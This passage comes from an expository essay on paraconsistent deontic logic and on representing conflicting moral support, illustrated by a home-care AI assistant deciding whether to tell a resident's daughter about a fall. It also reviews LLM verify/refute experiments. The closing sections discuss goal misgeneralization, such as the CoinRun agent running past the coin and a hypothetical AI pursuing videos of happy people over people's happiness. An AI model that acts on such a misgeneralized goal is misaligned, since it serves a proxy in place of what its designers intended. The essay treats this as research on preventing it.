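- OA → ¬O¬A, so whatever is obligatory is also permissible.
- If A is a theorem, so is OA.

In the usual interpretation, OA is true if A is true in every acceptable world, and there is always at least one acceptable world. No classical world makes both t and ¬t true, so Ot and O¬t can't both be true.

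The obvious repair is to drop the second principle, which rules out conflicts directly. But Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, shows that this isn't enough. Let e stand for "the assistant erases the record":

1. Ot
2. O¬t
3. O(t and ¬t), by combining the two obligations
4. (t and ¬t) → e, by explosion
5. Oe, because whatever follows from an obligatory act is obligatory too

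The result is *deontic explosion*, in which one conflict makes everything obligatory. Line 3 of the derivation combines obligations, line 4 uses explosion, and line 5 uses *inheritance*, the rule that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

### Refusing to combine obligations

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus thought obligations can really conflict, and that deontic logic shouldn't combine them automatically. In the home-care case, the agency wants the assistant to tell and the resident wants it not to, but nobody wants it to do both. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had applied a similar idea to discussions. If one speaker asserts A and another asserts not A, his logic doesn't combine the assertions into the single statement "A and not A".

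This remedy also blocks harmless combinations. If the assistant ought to check the resident's head and ought to bring a glass of water, we can no longer infer that it ought to do both. Wright describes a compromise that combines obligations only if the acts can be done together.

On its own, however, the compromise still permits Lewis's argument. From Ot, inheritance gives O(t or e), that the assistant ought to tell the daughter or erase the record. The assistant can do this without telling her, by erasing the record, so the compromise allows O(t or e) to combine with O¬t, and the result implies Oe. A designer who wants the compromise therefore has to restrict inheritance as well. Under one restriction that Wright lists, an obligation passes to its consequences only if the original act is permissible. Since O¬t makes telling impermissible, O(t or e) no longer follows.

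### Weakening negation

Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli proposed the first paraconsistent deontic logic in 1986. It keeps the rule for combining obligations but rejects the principle that a contradiction implies everything. An AI assistant using this logic can conclude that it ought both to disclose something and not to disclose it, which is impossible, without also concluding that it has an unrelated duty, such as erasing a record.

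Paraconsistent deontic logics, too, give up disjunctive syllogism. In an example that Wright uses, Smith ought to fight in the war or perform alternative service, and Smith ought not to fight. It seems to follow that Smith ought to perform alternative service, but most paraconsistent deontic logics can't derive this. A logic of formal inconsistency can, if we add the premise that "Smith fights" ought to be consistent.

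Blocking explosion can also leave the mistake behind a contradiction uncorrected. Vaz and Maruchi discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. Standard deontic logic derives both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Earlier researchers had used paraconsistent logics to contain this conflict, but Vaz and Maruchi object that nobody in the story faces conflicting duties. The mistake is in how standard deontic logic handles "if", and a logic that tolerates the conflict doesn't explain what went wrong.

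### Letting some norms defeat others

A third approach treats norms as default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. The philosopher John Horty has developed such a theory of reasons, in which some defaults can take priority over others. If a head injury gives the duty to tell priority over the duty to keep quiet, an assistant that learns of the injury ought to call.

Many ordinary conflicts fit W. D. Ross's distinction between *prima facie* duties, which other duties can outweigh, and what a person ought to do all things considered. Suppose a murderer at the door asks where your friend is. You have a prima facie duty not to lie and another to protect your friend, but all things considered you ought to lie.

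If no priority settles the conflict, the system finds the largest sets of default rules that are consistent with the facts. The home-care case has two such sets, one with the duty to tell and one with the duty not to tell. A *skeptical* reasoner accepts only what follows from both sets. A *credulous* reasoner picks one set and accepts everything that follows from it.

Wright implements the credulous version with *answer set programming*, in which a program lists facts and rules with exceptions, and a solver searches for the sets of conclusions that fit them. In his central example, from the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, one law requires punishing killers, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. The obvious program would be "punish killers unless they are minors" and "don't punish minors unless they are killers". But this minor falls under both exceptions, so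 neither rule applies and the program gives no verdict.

Wright therefore ties each exception to the opposite verdict. The equivalent rules for the assistant would be:

- If there was a fall, the assistant ought to tell, unless it ought not to.
- If the resident asked for privacy, the assistant ought not to tell, unless it ought to.

The solver starts with a candidate set of conclusions, deletes every rule whose exception is in the set, and works out what follows from the remaining rules. If the result matches the candidate, the candidate is an answer. One candidate is "there was a fall, the resident asked for privacy, and the assistant ought to tell". The solver deletes the rule about privacy, and the rule about falls then yields the duty to tell, so this candidate is an answer. The candidate with the duty not to tell is an answer for the same reason. A candidate that contains only the two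 facts fails because the solver keeps both rules, and their conclusions contradict each other.

A longer version of Wright's program also records which law was overridden in each answer and rejects any answer that contains no ruling. Someone still has to choose among the remaining answers. In another of Wright's cases, a person shoots an attacker after trying to retreat, and the program finds one answer in which the shooting is forbidden and one in which it is permitted. Criminal law has long accepted self-defence as a justification, so Wright adds that exception to the rule against murder, which leaves only the answer that permits the shooting.

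An older method chooses automatically by giving each norm a weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, built it into a planning problem for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. The robot could suspend any norm for a time, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and preventing injury to humans 40,000. In one test, broken glass lay on the floor while a person in the next room was on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass carried a penalty of 200. The robot instead interrupted the call with a warning and left the glass there, for a penalty of about 104. The method always gives an answer, but it relies on exact weights, which are as hard to justify here as they were for welfare and autonomy.

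Vaz Silva and Skurt (2026), in *Modal Extensions for CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics*, argue that defeasible methods can't help with genuine dilemmas, in which two conflicting obligations both hold all things considered. Philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas exist. A designer who doubts that they do has good reason to prefer ranked norms.

### What recent systems derive

Mishra and Sarma use a deontic version of LP to model a dilemma from the Indian epic *Mahabharata*. The warrior Arjuna ought to kill the enemy, who have unjustly seized his family's kingdom, and ought not to kill them, because they include his elders and teachers. In this logic, OA is true if A is true in every acceptable world, false if A is false in at least one, and both otherwise. Arjuna's two obligations can both be at least true only if "Arjuna kills the enemy" has the value "both" in every acceptable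 world. The two obligations then also have the value "both", and arbitrary other obligations don't follow from them.

This avoids deontic explosion but has serious drawbacks. Because "Arjuna ought to kill the enemy" is both true and false, its denial is also at least true, so a conflict between two duties becomes a contradiction about whether each duty exists. In addition, Arjuna both kills and doesn't kill in every acceptable world. Likewise, the home-care assistant would both tell and not tell the daughter, and it is hard to see how an assistant could use such worlds as a guide.

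Vaz and Coniglio's semantics allows conflicting duties without implying that those duties both exist and don't exist. A *swap structure* gives each statement two entries, one for whether the statement holds and one for whether its negation holds. Unlike Belnap's rules, its rules for compound statements determine only whether the compound holds and often leave open whether its negation does. If t and ¬t both hold in every acceptable world, those worlds are contradictory and both Ot and O¬t hold, but ¬Ot doesn't have to.

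Vaz and Coniglio also distinguish weak dilemmas from strong ones. In the deontic version of C1, an assistant can have both an obligation to tell (Ot) and an obligation not to tell (O¬t). But C1 also has a strong negation, which combines "not t" with the claim that t is consistent. If the second obligation uses strong negation, every statement follows. Their example of a weak dilemma is a student who is offered a concert ticket on the night of a class, and of a strong one, Sophie's choice, in which a prisoner in a Nazi camp has to choose which of her two children to save. C2 and the systems above it in da Costa's series can tolerate conflicts that use C1's strong negation.

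Distinguishing dilemmas by the strength of their negation seems to fit the examples poorly. Sophie's choice is worse than the student's because a child will die, not because it involves a stronger kind of "not". Each higher system also has an even stronger negation of its own, which brings back explosion. Vaz and Coniglio leave open whether the distinction matters in real situations.

Vaz and Maruchi prefer a system called DPI, which marks acts instead of statements. The mark means that the act belongs to a situation without a dilemma. If the designer marks telling and the assistant then derives obligations both to tell (Ot) and not to tell (O¬t), every act becomes obligatory. Only the obligations are affected, so the assistant's beliefs about the tablets stay the same. Someone who thinks there are no real dilemmas can mark every act. Vaz and Maruchi suggest that people recognise a dilemma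 by experiencing it as one where they can't avoid doing wrong. A machine would presumably need another way to recognise dilemmas.

Vaz Silva and Skurt don't use contradictory worlds. In their *bi-neighbourhood semantics*, each world has one list of obligations and another of rejected obligations. Putting "tell" and "don't tell" on the first list doesn't add anything else to it. Combining obligations and inheritance are both optional conditions. Even in the basic version, where ordinary contradictions imply everything, conflicting obligations don't make everything obligatory. The drawback is that negation is very weak. For example, the assistant can't infer "the daughter knows" from "it is not the case that the daughter doesn't know".

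| System, given Ot and O¬t | Does O(t and ¬t) follow? | When does everything become obligatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Yes | Immediately |
| Deontic LP | Yes | Not from this conflict alone |
| Deontic C1 | Yes | If the "not" is strong |
| DPI | Yes | If the designer has marked t as free of dilemmas |
| Basic bi-neighbourhood system | No | Not from this conflict alone |

### When the two duties are different acts

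Most moral dilemmas don't have the form "ought to do A, ought not to do A". Sophie ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter, but can't save both. The assistant ought to inform the daughter (t) and ought to keep the resident's confidence (k), but can't do both. Neither act is the negation of the other, so one might doubt that a logic about negation can help.

Two arguments derive contradictions from these cases. One combines the duties into O(t and k) and adds Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". It follows that the assistant can do both, which contradicts the description of the case. The other uses inheritance. Informing the daughter means not keeping the confidence, so if the assistant ought to inform her, it ought not to keep it. But it also ought to keep it, and standard deontic logic doesn't allow both. People who believe in dilemmas therefore usually reject at least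 one principle from each argument.

Vaz and Maruchi reply that conflicting duties cause the problem in either form, and that their logics would block both arguments. In those logics, "not both t and k" no longer implies "if t, then not k", which blocks the argument from inheritance. This is not very reassuring, because the assistant has to take into account that calling the daughter would break the confidence. A designer could add this directly, as "necessarily, if t, then not k". The assistant would then derive Ok and O¬k, a conflict these logics can tolerate.

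The argument from Kant's principle is harder to answer. Vaz and Coniglio point out that the "not" in "it is not possible to do both" might be an ordinary classical negation. If so, the contradiction is classical too, and treating other statements paraconsistently can't stop it from implying everything. The designer would have to stop combining obligations or give up Kant's principle. Weakening negation alone therefore seems unable to deal with moral dilemmas. It is better suited to the agency's policy, where the contradiction is in the text.

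### Tolerating a conflict and settling it

Wright mainly objects that a logic can block absurd conclusions without settling what anyone should do. A court that concludes it both ought and ought not to punish the minor still has to do one or the other. Wright follows Kant in holding that enforceable laws must be consistent, because people need an authoritative answer about their rights. He calls logics that merely admit the contradiction "useless for this purpose".

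Defenders can accept much of this. Mishra and Sarma acknowledge that their logic doesn't determine what Arjuna should do. In the epic, the god Krishna settles the matter by distinguishing ordinary duties from those of an extraordinary situation such as war, in which Arjuna must fight. Mishra and Sarma say that representing this reasoning would require a further logic that accounts for context. Kasenberg and Scheutz likewise think a machine needs one mechanism to stop a conflict from spreading through its reasoning and another to decide what to do. A paraconsistent logic can provide only the first.

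Wright's program also relies on decisions made outside it. The shooting case has one answer because criminal law had already settled it. In the case of the minor, the program finds two answers and requires a choice without supplying a reason for either. That requirement makes sense for a court, which has the authority to decide, but less sense for a home-care assistant, which would be choosing between the agency and the resident much as it would if it used a single score.

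The assistant could instead reason skeptically and accept only what holds in both answers. It would still give the tablets and log the fall, as it would with a paraconsistent logic. But it would not accept "the assistant may tell the daughter", "the assistant may water the plants", or the denial of either, so its conclusions would not distinguish the two cases. A four-valued record would show that the first is a glut and the second a gap.

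### Using the logic without believing contradictions

Someone can use a paraconsistent logic without thinking that any contradiction is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weak paraconsistency. On this view, contradictions come from human error, and the logic limits the damage until someone corrects them. *Dialetheism* is the stronger claim that some contradictions are true. Belnap's approach needs only the weaker view, since his truth values describe what a computer has been told. "Both" means that the policy supports telling the daughter and also supports the denial, whatever the moral truth is.

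Vaz and Maruchi argue that this reading doesn't work for genuine moral dilemmas. If Sophie's duties really conflict, the problem isn't in her information. The dilemma and Kant's principle together imply that she can save both children and that she can't, and they conclude that a person who accepts all this should accept that a contradiction is true. But the conclusion depends on Kant's principle and on combining the two duties. Someone who follows Marcus in rejecting the combination can believe that Sophie faces a real dilemma without believing any contradiction.

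A designer can leave that dispute unsettled but must specify what the assistant does when it finds the value "both". The two privacy clauses look like a drafting error, so the assistant should report them to the agency. If it treated every such conflict as a true contradiction, it would have no reason to ask anyone to fix the policy.

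## Measuring support for and against the same judgment

The four values make support all or nothing, but the evidence for a moral judgment often comes in degrees. One way to combine the logics with the intervals is to give each judgment two numbers from 0 to 1, one for the support in its favor and one for the support against it. The two numbers don't have to add up to 1.

The support for and against a judgment such as "the assistant may tell the daughter" can be turned into an interval. The lower end is the support for the judgment, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. Support of 0.3 for and 0.2 against gives [0.3, 0.8], and the width of 0.5 is the amount of possible support that is missing. Support of 0.7 for and 0.6 against gives [0.7, 0.4], which isn't an interval, because no probability is both at least 0.7 and at most 0.4. Intervals can therefore express gaps, where the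 two numbers add up to less than 1, but not gluts, where they add up to more than 1. A system that kept only the difference between the two numbers would record 0.1 in both cases.

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) represents support for and against a statement as a point in a square with "true", "false", "both" and "neither" at its corners. Ordinary probabilities lie on the diagonal from "false" to "true", where support for and support against add up to 1. Intervals cover that diagonal and the half of the square on the "neither" side.

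### Probabilities with gaps and gluts

A figure such as 0.7 needs to be defined. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) starts with ordinary probabilities over possible states, but lets each state support a statement, its denial, both or neither. For example, the assistant may not know which of several revisions of the care agency's policy is in force.

| Version of the policy | Probability | Supports telling | Counts against telling |
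|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Restrictive | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Contradictory | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Silent | 0.1 | No | No |

The support for telling is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the support against it is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If p(A) is the total support for a statement A, three axioms govern it:

- p(A) is between 0 and 1.
- If A entails B in Belnap–Dunn logic, then p(A) is no higher than p(B).
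- p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

Ordinary probabilities obey all three axioms and also the rule that p(not A) = 1 − p(A), which Klein and colleagues drop. In the example, "the assistant may tell the daughter and may not tell her" has a probability of 0.4, and "it may or it may not" has a probability of only 0.9, because the silent version supports neither half. Klein and colleagues prove that every assignment satisfying the axioms comes from some model of this kind. However, the axioms are so permissive that giving every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies them all.

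The same two numbers can describe different situations. Support of 0.5 on each side could mean that the permissive and restrictive versions are equally likely, in which case the assistant should find out which one is in force. It could also mean that the contradictory and silent versions are equally likely, in which case finding out won't produce a clear answer. Both cases give the interval [0.5, 0.5], as does a fair coin.

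Klein and colleagues therefore also describe each statement by four numbers that add up to 1: pure belief, pure disbelief, uncertainty and conflict. In the policy example, these are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The width of the interval is uncertainty minus conflict, so a statement with a wide interval can still have conflict. For example, the interval [0.3, 0.8] could come from uncertainty of 0.5 and no conflict, or from uncertainty of 0.7 and conflict of 0.2.

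The one-number and four-number versions are equivalent if the one-number version assigns a probability to every compound statement, because conflict is p(A and not A). A system that stores only p(A) and p(not A) can't calculate the conflict from them.

### Learning that a clause exists

Suppose someone at the agency confirms that the policy contains a clause permitting staff to tell relatives. The assistant rules out the restrictive and silent versions and rescales the remaining probabilities to about 0.43 for the permissive version and 0.57 for the contradictory one. Support for telling rises to 1, but support against it falls only from 0.6 to 0.57, and conflict rises from 0.4 to 0.57. With ordinary probabilities, becoming certain of a statement reduces the probability of its denial to 0.

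The assistant also has to distinguish "there is no permissive clause" from "there is a clause against telling". The first leaves only the restrictive and silent versions, and nothing supports telling. The second leaves the restrictive and contradictory versions, and the support for telling is still about 0.67.

When the informant is only 90 percent sure that the permissive clause exists, the assistant can use Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The rule rescales the probabilities of the versions that contain the clause so that they add up to 0.9, and those of the other versions so that they add up to 0.1. The order of such updates can affect the result, unlike the order of updates on evidence treated as certain.

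These rules work by rescaling probabilities, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. If a designer initially gives contradictory policies zero probability, the assistant can never learn from these updates that the policy contradicts itself. Klein and colleagues show a more basic problem in two earlier frameworks, which implicitly treated all statements as independent, so learning about one could never change the support for another.

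### Adding reliability

*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, August 2026) added a mark for reliable information. It works like the consistency mark in the logics of formal inconsistency, but because the paper's logic also allows gaps, it restores excluded middle as well as explosion.

The mark divides belief and disbelief each into a firm part and a revisable part, so each statement now has six regions. Borja Macías and colleagues illustrate them with religious belief in a country: convinced theists, theists with doubts, people with reasons on both sides, atheists with doubts, convinced atheists, and people with no reasons either way.

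Probabilities can be defined with one number, with three (support for, support against and reliability) or with six, and all three versions are provably equivalent. The equivalence holds across the whole language, not for a single statement. For example, if the agency's policy has 0.7 support for telling, 0.6 against and a reliability of 0.2, the reliable part could be for or against telling.

To update on evidence about all six regions, the assistant rescales each one separately. To work out the effect on a second statement, it has to consider up to 36 combinations of regions. For evidence about only one number, the result is the same as Klein and colleagues'. But the new logic is more expressive because it has a second, classical "not", which lets the assistant express that a statement lacks support without implying that anything counts against it. The assistant can then write down "There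 is no permissive clause" and reason with it.

Borja Macías and colleagues explain reliability as unwillingness to change one's opinion, which doesn't imply that the opinion is right. Marking a judgment as reliable might suit a firm rule against destroying records. It seems a poor fit for the question of whether to tell the daughter, because it would treat a contested matter as settled.

### Asking a model to verify and to refute

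These frameworks don't specify how a machine should obtain its judgments. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) take them from a language model in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, an extended version of a 2025 paper. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. The claim counts as true if the model can only verify it, and false if the model can only refute it. If the model can do both or neither, the claim gets a separate value for that case and the system abstains.

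They tested this on facts, using 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the answers were correct. The larger models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the smaller ones were Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model three styles of prompt. For comparison, they also asked each model a single true-or-false question about each answer, with no option to abstain.

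The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a model identifies correct and incorrect answers.

| Test | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Share answered | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
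| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Asking two questions raised the score by about 0.06 on average, but the models left nearly half of the items unanswered. Some of the gain probably comes from skipping hard items. A fairer comparison would let the one-question method skip the same share of items, starting where its confidence was lowest. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may contradict themselves less.

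Allen and colleagues then connect the model to a program that reasons in a relative of Belnap–Dunn logic. The program uses a *tableau* method, which breaks compound statements into simpler ones and searches for a way they could all hold. They prove that the method remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values, meaning that it can prove everything that follows in the logic and nothing else. The proof does not guarantee that the model's answers are correct.

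The proof also needs each simple statement to keep the same value throughout, so the program stores the model's first verdict and reuses it. This meets the requirement but hides any instability, since the model might give a different verdict if asked again. Taking a majority vote over several answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In a demonstration, the program received 28 rules about medicines and 200 facts. Some rules were deliberately false, such as one stating that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The program concluded from that rule that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o refuted this, which produced a glut. The program drew 712 conclusions and found 92 gluts, without concluding that everything was true. This method is promising for checking the home-care assistant's information about tablets. But these gluts came from conflicts between the rules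 and the model, which are easier to interpret than conflicts within the model's own output.

### A third number for indeterminacy

*Neutrosophic* logic, developed by the mathematician Florentin Smarandache, adds a number for indeterminacy to those for truth and falsity. Each runs from 0 to 1, and their sum can be anything up to 3. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older OpenAI models to rate five statements this way, with five repetitions per model. One was the moral statement that lying to save an innocent life is both right and wrong.

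The table gives the average ratings. Its last column, which is not in their paper, gives the gap implied by the first two numbers, 1 minus truth minus falsity. A negative value means a glut.

| Statement | Truth | Falsity | Indeterminacy | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man 1.75 metres tall is tall | 0.562 | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.196 |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.450 | 0.305 | 0.475 | 0.245 |
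| "This sentence is false" | 0.120 | 0.370 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| The number of stars is even | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.865 | 0.560 |
| Lying to save a life is right and wrong | 0.605 | 0.470 | 0.530 | −0.075 |

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache focus on how often the three numbers add up to more than 1, which they call "hyper-truth". This happened in 66 percent of all ratings and in 95 percent of those for the moral statement. Random numbers would produce hyper-truth about 83 percent of the time, because the triples that add up to 1 or less fill only a sixth of the cube. Overall, the models therefore produced it less often than random numbers would. The paper compares the 66 percent with 50 percent, which it incorrectly gives as the random rate. A replication that it cites, with models from five other companies, found hyper-truth in 84 percent of ratings, almost exactly the random rate.

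A total above 1 doesn't indicate a contradiction. The statement about the stars has an average total of 1.305, mainly because its indeterminacy is high, while its truth and falsity add up to only 0.44.

Indeterminacy may not measure anything that the other two numbers don't. For the four statements that aren't moral, it mostly follows the implied gap, and across all the ratings its correlation with truth is −0.82. It also doesn't distinguish ignorance from paradox, since it averages 0.865 for both the statement about the stars and the self-contradictory sentence. Only the moral statement has high indeterminacy without an implied gap. That could be a sign of something distinct, but the evidence is twenty ratings of a single statement.

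The result is harder to interpret because the statement itself is that the lie is both right and wrong. A model that detects a clear moral conflict should therefore rate it as simply true. Measuring support on each side would require asking about "the lie is right" instead.

Indeterminacy would be more useful if it had a definite meaning. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) offers one by distinguishing "not known yet" from "unknowable". The assistant does not yet know whether the resident hit their head, but it can check. It may be impossible to know whether the number of stars is even. A designer could test a model's indeterminacy rating by checking whether it falls when the model receives more evidence, and whether it predicts which questions evidence can settle.

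Basu's logic also avoids the odd result that "both" and "neither" combine to give "false". Instead, "both" and "not known yet" combine to give "not known yet", because the answer could still change. As a result, however, "A or B" no longer always follows from A.

### From four values to a decision

Once the assistant has one of the four values, it still has to act. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* analyses conflicts between parties who may have missing or contradictory information about what each can do. It treats "true" as yes and "false" as no, so only "both" and "neither" need a decision. Each can be treated as yes or no, which gives four possible rules. The table applies these rules to two permissions under the agency's policy, which contradicts itself about telling the daughter and never mentions the plants.

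| Rule | May the assistant tell the daughter (both)? | May it water the plants (neither)? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | No | No |
| Precautionary | Yes | No |
| Contradiction-averse | No | Yes |
| Optimistic | Yes | Yes |

The name "precautionary" is surprising for a rule that acts on contradictory evidence. The model is meant to be run under all four rules to see which results stay the same. Neither result does here, so both depend on the choice of rule, which the designer should make openly. The conservative rule also has trouble when every option is contested. If the policy also contradicted itself about keeping quiet, the rule would permit neither telling the daughter nor keeping quiet, even though the assistant must do one or the other.

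The model has a separate safeguard against catastrophes. The designer lists forbidden states, such as one in which the record of the fall no longer exists, and removes them along with every state that could lead to one in a single move. If everyone stays within the remaining states, nobody can reach a forbidden one. This is almost true by definition, and the paper states that it doesn't guarantee anyone will stay there.

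The author checked many of the results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, including properties of the four rules and several theorems about stable outcomes. The check also exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which required that extra information never turn a yes into a no. The conservative rule turns a yes into a no when a judgment goes from "true" to "both", and it should, because a newly discovered privacy clause should be able to stop a phone call. The corrected version requires only that a yes stay a yes when a judgment moves up the truth order. Lean can confirm that such results follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions suit a moral conflict.

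### What a contradictory answer shows

Among these studies, only the neutrosophic experiment asked language models a moral question, and it used a single statement. Allen and colleagues tested only factual claims, from science and general knowledge to medicines. Basu's logic and the work on probabilities are purely mathematical, and the graph model's example is two nations deciding whether to escalate a conflict. None of this work measures how often current models contradict their own moral judgments when someone rewords or negates the question.

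The factual results show why such a measurement should be read with caution. About 30 percent of the claims came out as "both", although the questions had known answers. In one comparison on SimpleQA, the GPT models gave "both" 59 percent of the time and "neither" almost never, while the Claude models gave "both" 20 percent of the time and "neither" 30 percent. Since the questions were the same, the difference must come from the models. The GPT models may have tended to verify claims when asked to verify them and refute claims when asked to refute them. The rate of "both" also varied by topic, from 36 percent for history to 64 percent for video games, which is hard to explain by deep conflict in human values.

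A designer who looks for disputes only among "both" verdicts can miss some, because models also label some real disputes "neither". One model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America. GPT-4o gave the same verdict on whether aspirin is safe for the heart, although low doses protect some people and cause bleeding in others.

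Suppose that one moral question in five involves a real conflict, and a model answers "both" to 80 percent of those. If it also answers "both" to 30 percent of the other questions, only 40 percent of its "both" answers, or gluts, will be about real conflicts. If it does so for 59 percent of the others, the figure falls to about 25 percent. A glut is therefore weak evidence of a conflict until someone has measured how often the model produces gluts where there is none.

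An easy first check is to negate the statement. Because "not" swaps support for and support against, a model that can verify "the assistant may tell the daughter" should also be able to refute "the assistant may not tell the daughter". If it can't, or if its answers change when someone repeats or rewords the question, the model is unstable. Passing this check isn't enough, because a model that complies with every request to verify or refute a statement will also pass. The designer should add statements with support on only one side, such as "the assistant may poison the resident". A model that reports verifying this statement is only complying with the request.

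A stronger test removes the conflicting clauses one at a time. The model should answer "both" when the prompt contains both privacy clauses. Removing the clause against telling should change the answer to "true", and removing the permissive clause should change it to "false". Changing the resident's name or the order of the clauses should make no difference. If the answers follow this pattern, the glut comes from the policy. If the model still answers "both" after either clause is removed, the glut probably comes from the model.

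The same method works for moral reasons that no policy mentions. The designer can remove the resident's request for privacy from the story and see whether the support against telling falls. A fall would show that the model responds to the request, but not that people find the case difficult. To connect the glut to human values, researchers would have to put the same cases to people and ask each person separately for reasons on each side. If the model's gluts were much more common in cases that people find difficult than in easy cases, they would be useful evidence of moral conflict. The value "both" can't distinguish a group of people who are each torn from a group of confident people who disagree, but their answers would.

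## Whether these representations curb overconfident value extrapolation

A wide interval or a glut would be most useful in a case unlike any the assistant has seen. Suppose the home-care assistant learned its weight on welfare, w, from thousands of comparisons like the one between telling the daughter (T) and telling her with needless detail (D). T beats D by 0.5 points at every weight, so these comparisons give no information about w. Training still sets w to some value, perhaps 0.57 because of a random starting point. Then the resident asks the assistant to keep a fall secret. The choice between T and keeping the confidence (K) depends on w, and the assistant uses 0.57 as if the data had supported it.

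Overconfident value extrapolation occurs when a system fits one value function to familiar cases and then applies it with full confidence to cases where the data no longer determine the answer.

### Values that come apart

Overconfident value extrapolation usually happens when features that occurred together in training later occur separately. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call this *value splintering* in *Concept Extrapolation*. Their example is the old definition of death as the heart stopping, which worked while a stopped heart always came with the other signs of death. A police robot using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

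Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, gives a more worrying example in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI system learns from videos of happy people, which earn a high reward, and videos of sad people, which earn a low one. The goals "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit this data, but the second fits better because the rewards depended only on the videos. A powerful system that adopted the second goal might fill the universe with videos.

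*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the same failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Such varied training is the best remedy when a designer knows which features that occur together in training will later occur separately, but often nobody knows this.

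### Mixing two candidate values

Armstrong suggests keeping several candidates and combining them conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. Let R1 be the score for making people happy and R2 the score for making videos. Suppose the system has 100 units of resources, and each unit adds one point to whichever goal it serves.

| Units for people | Units for videos | R1 + R2 | log R1 + log R2 |
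|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −∞ |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 7.82 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 6.80 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | −∞ |

The plain sum is the same for every split, and if one goal gets even slightly more weight, the sum is highest when that goal gets all 100 units. The sum of logarithms is highest at 50 and 50. Logarithms have diminishing returns, so the first few units for either goal add more than the last few, and maximizing the sum never leaves a goal with nothing.

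If each unit put into videos produced 1,000 points of R2, maximizing the plain sum would put everything into videos. Maximizing the sum of logarithms would still give a 50-50 split, because multiplying R2 by 1,000 adds the same amount to the score of every split. The candidates therefore don't need a common unit.

They do need meaningful zero points, as the home-care case shows. Adding the logarithms of two scores ranks options in the same order as multiplying the scores. If the candidates are pure welfare and pure autonomy, urging the resident to tell the daughter (U) gets 5.3 × 5.3, or about 28.1. K gets 27 and T gets 16, so U ranks first, although no single weight would rank it first. But if the designer adds 2 to every welfare score, K beats U by 45 to 38.7.

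The result also depends on how the designer counts candidates. If the list included two nearly identical video goals, and the same videos served both, people would get only a third of the resources.

Armstrong calls the method "more a placeholder than a full method" and says it doesn't really work for directly opposed values. Human flourishing can coexist with a goal of making paperclips, but not with a goal of creating extreme suffering. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raises the case of someone who wants a high bank balance, which fits both "always keep it high" and "keep it high until a certain date, then make it low". Armstrong would ignore such sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at them. That seems sensible, but someone then has to judge which extensions are plausible before the mixing starts.

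### Five premises

Armstrong's mix is one way to act on a set of values. The general argument that a set makes a system less overconfident has five premises:

1. The data leave several extensions of a value open.
2. The set contains an acceptable one.
3. Its members disagree where extrapolation is unsafe.
4. The decision rule responds to that disagreement.
5. A safe option or a human is available.

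CoinRun and the happy videos are good evidence that data can leave several extensions open. The other premises are less secure.

In a paraconsistent record, a glut (support for both a claim and its denial) warns of a bad extrapolation only if another rule covers the new case and gives the opposite answer. If the police robot's only rule is that people whose hearts have stopped are dead, it will conclude that the transplant patient is dead and mark the conclusion "true", with no sign of a problem. If it also has a rule that people who walk and talk are alive, the record will support both "the patient died" and its denial once the patient recovers. The robot can then ask a doctor before it arrests anyone.

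### When the right value is missing

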